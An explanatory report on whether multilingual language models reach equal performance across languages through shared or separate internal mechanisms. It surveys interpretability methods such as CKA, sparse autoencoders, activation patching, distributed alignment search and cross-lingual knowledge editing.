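# Mechanistic degeneracy in multilingual language models: equal performance from different internal mechanisms

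## What does it mean for different mechanisms to give the same performance?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most of the widely used ones handle dozens of languages, using rules they learned in training rather than rules their developers wrote. Suppose such a model correctly completes the English prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" with "large", and the same prompt in Chinese with 大. It may use one internal route for both, which arrives at the idea of largeness and then picks a word in the language of the prompt. Or it may have separate English and Chinese routes that produce matching answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, asks whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether the languages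 have a common core.

Someone who sees only the prompts and answers cannot tell which mechanism produced the answers. There are also more than two possible mechanisms. The model might use a single route through English. Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, asked questions in six languages, such as what the main religion of Thailand is, and found signs that the model first retrieves the answer in English and then translates it. Multilingual training might also produce a mixture of shared processing and language-specific subsystems. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) considers this option alongside fully shared and fully language-specific processing.

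### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The smallest research models have only one or two layers, while large ones have several dozen. The layers contain attention heads and feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions, so information from the word "small" can reach the end of the sentence. MLP blocks process the information at a single position. Each head or block reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to the vector without overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

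Individual neurons in MLP blocks are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the model's activations (the internal numbers that a given input produces) that stand for something identifiable, such as plural number or smallness. They also look for circuits. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" for a small subgraph of the network, made up of some components and the links between them, that can do one task nearly as well as the complete model, or at least achieve a good part of its performance. Pythia-1.4b, an open research model, has 80,581 connections between its components, and one circuit they extracted for a simple copying task keeps 2.6% of them. The circuit a researcher finds depends on how the search draws the graph, selects the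 connections and measures success, so it is evidence about the mechanism (the parts of the model and the causal steps between them that produce the behaviour) but not quite the mechanism itself.

To learn whether a part of a model matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes the part's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input. If the model then fails, it needed that part. Activation patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt while researchers store its internal values. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt that lacks the crucial information. In the third, researchers repeat one of these runs, replace one part's value with its value from the other, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary, while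 putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, swapped features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This showed that the answer depended on an intermediate step, the state. They also found a shortcut that coexisted with the two-step route, so even a single answer in a single language can come from more than one mechanism.

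The same team traced the "opposite of small" prompt in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in the simplified causal graph for all three. Language-specific features then selected the output word. The model seems to use largely the same mechanism in each language, with differences in how much the shared features matter and in which features select the output, so two mechanisms can be partly the same. This is a case study, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those successes.

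### Degeneracy and redundancy

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that it is present throughout biology, from genes to populations. The standard example is the genetic code, in which several codons (three-letter units) stand for the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks of nerve cells that have entirely different ion channels and synapses yet fire in the same rhythm. Recordings from animals also show the same rhythm in individuals whose circuits vary.

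Degeneracy differs from redundancy, in which the spare parts are identical. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines has redundancy, while one with sails and oars has degeneracy. In good conditions, both may make a crossing in the same time. But bad fuel stops both engines, whereas a lack of wind disables the sails and leaves the oars usable. In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) base the distinction on the fact that structurally different elements may produce different outputs in different contexts.

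A language model could show either redundancy or degeneracy. If it stored the fact about Thailand in two sets of neurons that work in the same way, one for English prompts and one for Chinese, that would be close to redundancy. If it recalled the fact directly for English prompts but answered Chinese prompts by retrieving an English word and translating it, that would be degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense, and the Chinese route could fail at the translation step, which the English route doesn't have. The distinction is not always this clear, because two copies of the same procedure share their steps but not their parts, and correcting one copy may leave the other unchanged. It therefore matters whether a researcher who reports "different mechanisms" means different parts, different steps or both.

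Artificial networks can have very different weights and still perform the same computation. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on the same artificial sequences, from different random starting points. All three came close to the best accuracy the task allows, though their weights had almost nothing in common. Each contained a three-dimensional subspace, within a 64-dimensional internal state, that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. The three subspaces pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 once Schiffman allowed for the change of coordinates. Makou and colleagues found something similar in circuits they extracted for a single task, which had different connections but performed the same computation as far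 as their tests could detect. Different weights or connections are therefore weak grounds for saying that networks use different mechanisms.

Other networks do seem to differ in substance. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on four memory and decision tasks. They stopped training each network once its error fell to a fixed threshold, so that networks trained on the same task performed about equally well. Then they compared the networks' weights, their internal activity over time, and their responses to sequences twice as long as any in training. The networks varied on all three measures, and harder tasks made their internal activity more alike but their weights less alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper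 on motor control, treats the test on unfamiliar input as the one that bears on degeneracy itself. A research programme that recorded only differences in weights and activity would, in its words, "measure dispersion and call it degeneracy".

Researchers have not settled on a name for the multilingual case. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) ask exactly this question, whether models rely on shared features across languages or on language-specific computations with similar outputs, but they frame it in terms of sharing and interchangeability. Huang and Rajan use the term "solution degeneracy", and Makou and colleagues use "circuit degeneracy". *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses the biological term, "degeneracy", for networks that learned one task in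 several ways. "Mechanistic degeneracy" is a convenient label for different internal mechanisms that produce the same or nearly the same measured performance, but it is no more established than these other terms.

Two other concepts have similar names but are not the subject of this report. Researchers who study text generation use "degeneration" for output that collapses into repetition, which *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) examines. In the theory of training, "degeneracy" describes the loss landscape, which represents a network's error as height above the space of all possible parameter settings. The landscape is degenerate where it has flat directions, along which the parameters can change without changing the error. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks this property over the course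 of training. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, in which two of the weight matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product. Rescaling the first and undoing the change in the second gives the head different parameters but leaves its mechanism the same.

### How much sameness "the same performance" implies

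A report that a model performs equally well in two languages usually means that its average scores are equal. It could also make the stronger claim that the model gets the same items right in both. The strongest claim would be that the model gives the same output on every possible input.

Suppose a model takes the same 100-question test in English and in Chinese and gets 80 questions right in each language. The scores are equal, but the number of questions it gets right in both languages could be anywhere from 60 to 80. The overlap is 60 if the 20 questions it misses in English are all different from the 20 it misses in Chinese. Whether it answers correctly then depends on the language for 40 of the 100 questions. If it misses the same 20 questions in both languages, the overlap is 80 and the language makes no difference to which questions it gets right. If success in one language were independent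 of success in the other, the expected overlap would be 64.

Even an overlap of 80 does not show whether the two languages share a mechanism, because some questions are easier than others in both. Texts in both languages mention the capital of France often and the capital of a small province rarely, so two separate stores of knowledge, one learned from English text and the other from Chinese, could succeed and fail on the same items. A small overlap does not prove that the mechanisms are separate either. One shared store followed by an unreliable translation step would fail on different items in different languages, and Lu and colleagues observed failures in which the middle layers contained the correct English answer but the model then produced a wrong word in the target language.

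Studies of mechanism often require performance to match on every item, so that differences in success are not mistaken for differences in method. Bogdanov and Huang gave five models 250 school mathematics problems in six languages. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages with a usable record of its reasoning. That left 202 problems for the most consistent model and 60, under a quarter of the test, for the least consistent. Their results therefore describe only the problems on which multilingual reasoning works.

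A benchmark cannot establish that two models behave the same on every input, because it samples only a tiny part of what a user could type. In theoretical work, Bushnaq and colleagues note that two networks can have equal average error and still be different functions, wrong in different places. They propose a "behavioural loss", which is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the inputs in a dataset. It is zero only when the networks agree on every input in the dataset, a much stricter condition than an equal score, though inputs outside the dataset remain untested. Comparing behaviour between languages is harder still, because "large" and 大 are different outputs and someone has to decide which pairs count as the same answer.

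Two systems can give the same answer to every question and still use different methods. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which approximates the sum while another computes its last digit. A schoolchild adds the ones, carries, and adds the tens. Two machines built on these two procedures could agree on all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which are few enough to check in full. Philosophers call this general idea multiple realizability.

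### Two languages, two models, or two monolingual models

Claims about shared or separate mechanisms also depend on what a study compares. The most direct comparison is between two languages inside one model. Both prompts pass through the same weights, so an attention head in the English run is the same head in the Chinese run. A researcher can ablate that head and check whether performance drops in both languages, or copy an activation from one run into the other.

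Two models that work in the same language have no such correspondence. Head 5 in one has no special relation to head 5 in the other, so the researcher must first find a way to match their internal states. Results differ on whether separate models share mechanisms. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a study of models with about a billion parameters, finds the same capability in several model families with a different implementation in each, and compares this to vision, for which vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods evolved different proteins. Schiffman, by contrast, finds that in six language models from four families a single direction in the internal state governs whether a verb agrees with a singular or a plural subject, and that this direction aligns across the models. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because a low-dimensional subspace can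 match between two models even when their individual components do not, much as it did in the three small transformers.

The remaining comparison is between models that each learned only one language, which *The Same But Different* (2024) includes in its study of whether circuit components recur across languages. These models help explain why languages share components. A multilingual model must fit all its languages into a fixed number of parameters, which alone may lead it to reuse components. An English-only model and a Chinese-only model don't have this constraint, so if they learn the same procedure, the task itself probably favours it. A difference between them is harder to interpret, because they also have different training texts and random starting points, and Huang and Rajan's networks diverged even though each group had the same task. It would help to know how much two English-only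 models differ from each other before attributing the difference to language.

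## How can one tell whether two languages use the same mechanism?

Researchers compare two languages inside one model using three kinds of evidence. The weakest is similarity between the activations the two languages produce. Overlap between the circuits found for each language is stronger. The strongest is causal transfer, in which a component, direction or edit that controls behaviour in one language also controls it in the other.

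The ranking follows from the difference between associations (A goes with B) and interventions (changing A changes B). In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction and argue that an association cannot support a claim about what an intervention would do. Interventions have limits too. Altering a layer shows how that alteration affects the answers to the prompts tested, but not that the model computes those answers only in that layer.

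### Similar activations

The simplest associational tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If a probe trained on English sentences also works on Italian ones, the model represents number similarly in both languages. But the probe shows only that the information is present. Later layers may not use it, or an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the answer. A flexible enough probe can also learn labels that have nothing to do with the model's computation. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, give this as a reason the field moved towards methods that alter activations.

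Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations and needs no labels. Suppose a model solves the same problems in English and in French. Let X be a table of its English activations at one layer, with a row for each problem and a column for each coordinate, and let Y be the French table with the problems in the same order. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is:

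CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The raised T swaps a table's rows and columns, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed the measure for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* and show that the numerator compares similarities between examples. CKA, which runs from 0 to 1, is therefore high when problems that produce similar activations in English also do so in French.

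Rotating all the activations in one table does not change CKA. This helps when comparing separately trained models, whose coordinates have no natural correspondence, but it can mislead when both languages run through one model. If the French activations were a rotated copy of the English ones, CKA would be 1, even though the next layer's weights respond to fixed directions and the French information would lie in different directions from the English.

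Scores can also be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and that this baseline grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples. In an extreme case, two tables of independent random numbers, each with 60 rows and 3,072 columns, score about 0.98. Llama-3.2-3B, which Bogdanov and Huang studied, has activations of that width and solved only 60 of their problems in all six languages. Real activations vary mainly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower, but a raw score means little unless one knows that level.

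To estimate the score expected by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one table, so that each example is paired with the wrong partner, and recompute the score many times. They count a real score as similarity only if it is above nearly all the shuffled ones. A researcher who searches many layers and reports the best match must repeat the search on the shuffled data, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. After this correction, most of the convergence that CKA had seemed to show between vision and language models disappeared, although agreement about which examples are close neighbours remained. CKA can also miss similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving one data point in one of two identical sets of activations reduced their CKA almost to zero.

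A finer comparison looks at which features are active. Researchers often obtain features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of the model under study. It turns each activation vector into scores for thousands of candidate features, keeps only the highest few, and tries to rebuild the vector from those. In the version that Bogdanov and Huang used, the two steps are:

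f = ReLU(TopK(W₁x + b₁))

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the activation vector, f is the list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction. W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. TopK sets all but the K highest scores to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Since only a few features can be active at once, each has to capture a pattern that recurs often enough to help reduce this difference. Bogdanov and Huang's autoencoders had 8,192 to 12,288 features, with at most 128 active at a time.

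Jaccard overlap is the number of features active in both languages divided by the number active in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two languages depends on the measure. Suppose 128 features are active in English and 128 in French, with 64 in common. The shared fraction is 64 out of 128, or 0.50. The Jaccard score divides by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined, 128 + 128 − 64 = 192, which gives 0.33. Two random sets of 128 features out of 8,192 would have about two in common, so 64 is far more than expected by chance, but some features are active on almost any input. Bogdanov and Huang found that in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, about 90% of active features were shared even when the problems in the two languages were different.

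The features also depend on the autoencoder. Joshi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder finds one compact description of the activations, which need not be the only one. Boguraev and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders find interpretable-looking features even in untrained models, and that retraining an autoencoder produces different features.

Bogdanov and Huang tested whether more similar features are also more interchangeable. At each of 78 layers across five models, they trained a second autoencoder with an added objective that rewarded similar features for the same problem regardless of language. CKA similarity rose at nearly every layer. But when they swapped feature values between languages, the new features disturbed the output less per swapped feature than the old ones at only 39 of the 78 layers. In Gemma, the similarity scores rose while the swaps became more disruptive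 at all 16 layers tested.

### Overlapping circuits

A researcher can also compare circuits to see which components matter in each language. The researcher picks a task that exists in both languages, runs the same circuit search on English and Chinese prompts, and compares the resulting lists of components or connections, as *The Same But Different* does for grammatical tasks. Jaccard overlap can measure how similar these lists are too.

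Ablating each circuit changes the model's behaviour, but these interventions test only one language at a time. The comparison between languages only counts the heads that the two circuits share. A shared head may do different jobs, for instance carrying a noun's number in one language and its gender in the other. A low count is also ambiguous, since a search can return different circuits for the same mechanism.

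The count also needs a baseline. Makou and colleagues' copying circuit kept about 2,100 of the 80,581 connections in Pythia-1.4b. Two random selections of that size would share about 54 connections, a Jaccard score of roughly 0.01. Almost any two real circuits should overlap more than this, because some connections probably help with nearly every task. A fairer lower baseline is the overlap between circuits for two unrelated tasks in the same language. Running the search on two separate sets of English prompts for the same task gives an upper baseline. If those circuits overlap by only 0.6, an English–Chinese overlap of 0.55 is close to the highest the method could show.

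### Causal transfer

Activation patching works between languages much as it does within one. For example, the base might be the English prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" and the source a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "hot". The researcher copies the activation at some layer and position in the Chinese run to the corresponding place in the English run. If the model now answers "cold", the Chinese activation held the content in a form that the English computation could use. If it answers 冷, the Chinese word for "cold", the patch also carried over the language. If it still answers "large", either the copied activation does not hold the content or the two languages encode it differently.

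The source could instead be the Chinese version of the same question. This swap tests functional interchangeability, meaning that values from one language can replace those from another without changing the output. The test is weak on its own, because patching a part that does nothing also leaves the output unchanged. A convincing study needs both kinds of swap, and must show that the answer changes when the content differs but not when only the language does.

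Researchers also have to decide which token positions correspond, since translations rarely have the same number of tokens. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a set of tests for methods of this kind, lines up the last token of each phrase. Bogdanov and Huang count backwards from the end of the model's reasoning. Even with good alignment, copying a whole activation carries over everything in it, including language and writing system, so researchers have looked for ways to copy only part of it.

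Bogdanov and Huang copy the values of features that both languages use from one language to the other. Suppose the model has solved the same problem in English and German. They pass an activation vector from each solution through the sparse autoencoder and find the features active in both. They replace the English values of those features with the German ones, leave the other English features unchanged, and decode the result. Since the autoencoder never reconstructs a vector perfectly, they add back the part of the English vector that it missed, so that nothing else changes. The model then continues from the altered vector.

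They measure the disturbance by KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), summed over every possible next token, where p is the token's probability before the swap and q is its probability afterwards. The result is zero if the swap changes no probabilities. They divide it by the number of swapped features so that layers with many shared features do not look worse just because more of the vector has changed. The test excludes features that only one language uses. If the languages shared 6% of their active features, those might be perfectly interchangeable even though the other 94% did most of the computation, and did it differently in each language.

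In distributed alignment search, the researcher first names a variable, such as grammatical number, and then searches for the direction in the activations that controls it. This does not require a ready-made list of features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as a form of activation patching in transformed coordinates.

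*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why the coordinates matter with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons, each of which mixes the two inputs, and it answers "true" when their values add up to more than 1.8. For inputs 0 and 1 the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". For inputs 1 and 1 they hold 0.60 and 1.28, so it is "true". To change the first input from 0 to 1 inside the network, someone might copy the first neuron's value from the second run into the first. The total is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false". The network does represent its first input, but across both neurons, so a test that changes only one of them can miss it.

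The intervention in distributed alignment search, in its one-dimensional form, is:

new activation = b + (s·a − b·a)a

The vector b is the activation from the base input, s is the activation from the source input, and a is a direction of length 1. The dot product s·a is the amount of s that lies along a. The formula replaces the base's amount along a with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. In the tiny network, the right direction is (0.94, 0.34). The amount along it is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, which are the two values of the first input. The intervention produces the activation (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

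In a real model, researchers don't know the direction beforehand, so they start with a random one, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust the direction by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the source's answer. Boguraev and colleagues do this with English pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which call for "is" and "are". To test transfer, they then use the English direction, without further training, to swap activations between the matching Italian sentences, which call for "è" and "sono".

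Their measure, from *CausalGym*, is the logarithm of the change in odds. If the model's odds are nine to one for "è" over "sono" before the swap and nine to one for "sono" over "è" after it, the odds have changed 81-fold and the score is about 4.4. A score of zero means the swap had no effect. Across four models and three grammatical constructions, Boguraev and colleagues found more transfer between languages than in their controls. Researchers can apply the same logic to weights by editing a stored fact in one language and asking about it in another.

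Successful transfer means that two languages share a variable that affects the answer, but the rest of the mechanism may differ. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual form as well as singular and plural. A direction for grammatical number found in English might transfer imperfectly to Arabic, and one could not tell from the score that the dual was the reason.

Researchers may also misidentify the variable. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues found part of a language model's activations that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that it encoded the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Similarly, a direction that seems to encode grammatical number in two languages could instead encode matching pairs of translated words.

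### Controls

A search that adjusts itself until it produces the desired answer may succeed even in a network that hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues tried distributed alignment search on untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed in small ones, but in networks with hidden layers far wider than their input, it found directions that partly controlled the output. Arora and colleagues found that the method had by far the largest effect of the seven they compared, but that it could also make a model produce arbitrary answers. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, it scored 10.7, while directions taken from probes scored 3.7. After they adjusted for performance on arbitrary answers, it scored 3.3 and the probes scored 4.2.

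Transfer studies therefore need several controls:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | Applies the intervention in the language where they found it | The most transfer one could expect |
| Unrelated input | Takes values from a different problem, or tries a number direction on a different construction | That the effect depends on the content |
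| Random labels | Checks whether "man"/"men" also switches the model between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run" | That the intervention does not simply force any output |
| Random values or direction | Shuffles the feature values, or swaps along an arbitrary direction | That a change of similar size would not do the same |
| New labels | Uses the same sentences with different grammatical continuations | That the direction is not tied to particular words |

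Boguraev and colleagues used the new labels to test the translated-words explanation. Their directions generally still worked, which is evidence against that explanation, but they could not run this control for gender agreement.

Bogdanov and Huang's swaps between languages were less disruptive than swaps with a different problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and less disruptive than shuffled values in 13 of 14. Their same-language control is less informative because it used one recorded solution as both base and source, which made the disruption zero by construction. That result confirms that the code works, but swaps between two different English solutions to the same problem would also cause some disruption. They recorded only one solution per problem in each language, so they could not separate the effect of changing language from the effect of solving the problem in different words.

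### Deciding that two mechanisms are the same

These methods can give different results for the same pair of languages, so researchers also need to define "the same". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which mechanisms can correspond. Functional correspondence, the minimum, means that the components do the same job, so that, for example, ablating them has the same effect. Components correspond developmentally if they emerge at similar points in training, and positionally if they sit at similar depths. Relational correspondence concerns their connections, such as whether one type of head always passes information to another. Configurational correspondence means that they occupy similar regions of weight or activation space.

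Trott devised the axes for comparing separate models, but they can also be used to compare two languages in one model. Circuit overlap is mainly evidence of positional and relational correspondence, and a direction that transfers between languages is evidence of functional and configurational correspondence. None of the methods above tests developmental correspondence, since that test requires copies of the model saved during training.

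Two models can match on one axis and differ on another even when they are trained on the same language. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in 36 English-language Pythia models, covering four sizes with nine random starting points each. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in models of every size, and a curve based on training step alone explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head showed the pattern. The heads' positions varied much more. A French and an English model having their previous-token heads in different layers would therefore be poor evidence, on its own, that language caused the difference. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to, and did not intervene to confirm what the heads do.

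Long (2025) proposes a pass-or-fail rule instead in the NeurIPS workshop paper *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a model translates into French, which often requires a choice of gender, and a researcher thinks a certain circuit carries the gender of the person described. The researcher writes each sentence in English, German and Spanish with the same meaning, then checks three things. Ablating the circuit must damage the choice of gender (necessity). Copying its activations from a sentence about a man into one about a woman must push the translation towards the masculine, even if the two sentences are in different languages (sufficiency). These effects must hold across the languages, and copying the circuit's activations between sentences with the same meaning must change almost nothing (invariance). Copying activations from parts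 of the model that carry only the language or script must also have little effect.

The triangulation score is the proportion of such interventions that turn out as predicted. It has to pass a threshold in every language separately, so a circuit that fails in Spanish fails the test even if its average score is high. To set the threshold, Long suggests running the test on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a level that few of them reach. *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, the workshop abstract, words the rule differently, requiring that the relation between the circuit's internal states and the task score stay the same across languages, and that interventions have sufficiently large effects in a consistent direction. Long lays out experiments on several model families but reports no results, so this work does not yet show how many published circuits would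 pass.

Triangulation allows each language to have its own circuit, with a learned map that translates activations from one to the other. This is sensible because a mechanism can be partly shared, but it means that passing the test does not show that the languages use the same parts. A very flexible map could also perform part of the computation itself, so Long fits it on separate examples and limits how much it can distort the activations. Failing the test is also ambiguous, because under degeneracy a circuit that works only in Chinese can be a real mechanism, though Long at one point treats language-specific circuits as spurious and language-agnostic ones as genuine.

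Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that two languages use the same steps. The model that recalls Thailand's main religion directly in English, but goes through an English word in Chinese, could pass a test that swaps one country for another in both languages, because both routes depend on the country in the question. To distinguish the routes, a researcher would have to treat the intermediate English word as a separate variable and check whether changing it changes the Chinese answer.

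## Can the same fact be stored separately for each language?

A model that correctly names Alan Turing's birthplace in both English and Hebrew may hold one record of the fact for both languages or a separate record for each. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* by editing a model to give a false answer in one language, then asking the same question in others. If the languages share a record, the false answer should appear in all of them. If only the edited language changes, the others presumably get their answer from somewhere else. This is a causal transfer test on the model's weights, and what it can establish depends on how the edit works.

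### How an edit changes a fact

Knowledge editing means altering a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question while its other answers stay the same. Two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat part of an MLP block as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject such as "Alan Turing", the first half of the block produces a vector k, called the key. A table of weights W then turns the key into a value, Wk, which carries information about Turing. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, write the change that ROME makes to W as:

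ΔW = r(kᵀC⁻¹) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here r is the value that would produce the false answer minus the current value. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ makes the change smaller in directions that many other keys use. Multiplying ΔW by Turing's key gives exactly r, so the edited block produces the value for the false answer.

MEMIT makes many such edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Fine-tuning, the simplest alternative, trains the model a little more on a sentence containing the false answer.

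### Consistency and sharing

Ifergan and colleagues built CLIKE, a dataset of about 35,000 facts and fill-in-the-blank prompts in 13 languages and seven scripts. It covers 14 relations, such as birthplace, and phrases each relation in three ways per language. They tested four main models with about seven billion parameters each: BLOOM, which is multilingual; Qwen, which is mainly Chinese and English; and Llama 2 and Mistral, which they class as English models. In each language, they edited 500 facts that the model knew, replacing the correct answer with a false but plausible one, such as a different city. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so the results describe early and fairly small models.

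The first measure is cross-lingual consistency. If K(l) is the set of facts that a model answers correctly in language l, the consistency from l₁ to l₂ is:

C(l₁, l₂) = |K(l₁) ∩ K(l₂)| / |K(l₁)|

This is the probability that the model can recall a fact in l₂, given that it can recall it in l₁. Swapping the two languages can change the value. Of the facts Llama 2 could recall in Russian, it could also recall 30% in English, but of those it could recall in English, it could recall only 8% in Russian.

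The second measure is representation sharing. Let E(l₁, l₂) be the set of facts for which an edit made in l₁ produces the false answer in l₂. Then:

SR(l₁, l₂) = |E(l₁, l₁) ∩ E(l₁, l₂)| / |E(l₁, l₁)|

This is the probability that the false answer appears in l₂, given that the edit worked in l₁.

Consistency exceeded sharing in every model. Mistral answered correctly about a fact in 2.77 languages on average, while edits to the model took effect in 1.96, including the language of the edit. Qwen had the smallest gap, with averages of 1.91 and 1.54. These averages cover different sets of facts, so individual language pairs are more informative. The table gives some results for Llama 2 with MEMIT edits.

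| Languages | Known facts also known in the second language | Edits that reach the second language | Edits that reach other phrasings in the first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 55% | 54% | 59% |
| Bulgarian to Ukrainian | 34% | 38% | 52% |
| Bulgarian to Italian | 57% | 9% | 52% |
| Chinese to Japanese | 42% | 4% | 37% |
| Hebrew to Arabic | 67% | 1% | 19% |

Of the facts Llama 2 answered correctly in Bulgarian, it answered more correctly in Italian than in Ukrainian. Yet edits made in Bulgarian carried over to Ukrainian, which also uses Cyrillic, about four times as often as to Italian. Script was the main divide in all the models, probably in part because of how they split text into tokens. Further training did little to reduce this divide. In versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with extra training in Chinese and Hebrew respectively, still no more than 10% of edits carried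 over between English and the added language.

The last column is the same-language control, and it makes the Hebrew result less striking. A Hebrew edit changed only 19% of the answers to Hebrew phrasings of the same fact, so 19% is roughly the most we could expect in Arabic. The divide between scripts still remains, because English edits worked nearly as well in French as in English, while Hebrew edits almost never worked in Arabic. Fine-tuning did much worse on this control. Ifergan and colleagues report that it succeeded on at least 98% of the edited English prompts but on only 6% to 30% of English phrasings overall, so the models seem to have learned the wording of the prompts more than the facts.

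High consistency can also occur without a shared stored fact. Llama 2 answered only 4% of the Hebrew questions and 6% of the Arabic ones correctly. If many of those correct answers were guesses, such as the most common religion or sport, the model could have guessed the same answer in both languages without having stored the fact in either.

The models gave the correct answer for 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but for only 27.6% in their best language. Combining the correct answers from all languages would have given about 54% more than the best language alone. The abstract's figure for the possible gain, "up to 150%", does not fit these numbers. Even 54% may be too high, because it counts one correct answer in up to 39 attempts (three phrasings in each of 13 languages) as knowledge of the fact.

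### Does a failed edit reveal a second record?

This failure to transfer could occur even if the languages share one record of the fact, because an edit could change the route from an English prompt to the answer and leave that record untouched. Later work has sometimes treated the result as evidence of duplicate storage, including *Skill Issue* (2026), which cites it to support the claim that knowledge is often "stored twice rather than shared".

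The formula for ROME shows how this could happen. If someone edits a fact in English and then asks about it in Hindi, the Hindi prompt produces its own key, k₂. The edited weights add αr to the Hindi value, where:

α = (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The whole change reaches the Hindi prompt when the two keys are identical (α = 1), and none of it does when α is 0. Verma and colleagues measured α in the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B. For German it peaked at about 0.4, near layer 12, and for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Very little of an English edit would therefore reach a Hindi prompt, even if the model originally looked up the fact in another layer that both languages use.

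An edit can succeed in a different place from where the fact is stored. Researchers often locate a fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that, once the choice of layer was taken into account, tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Verma and colleagues likewise caution that the layer an editing method changes is not necessarily where the model stores the fact.

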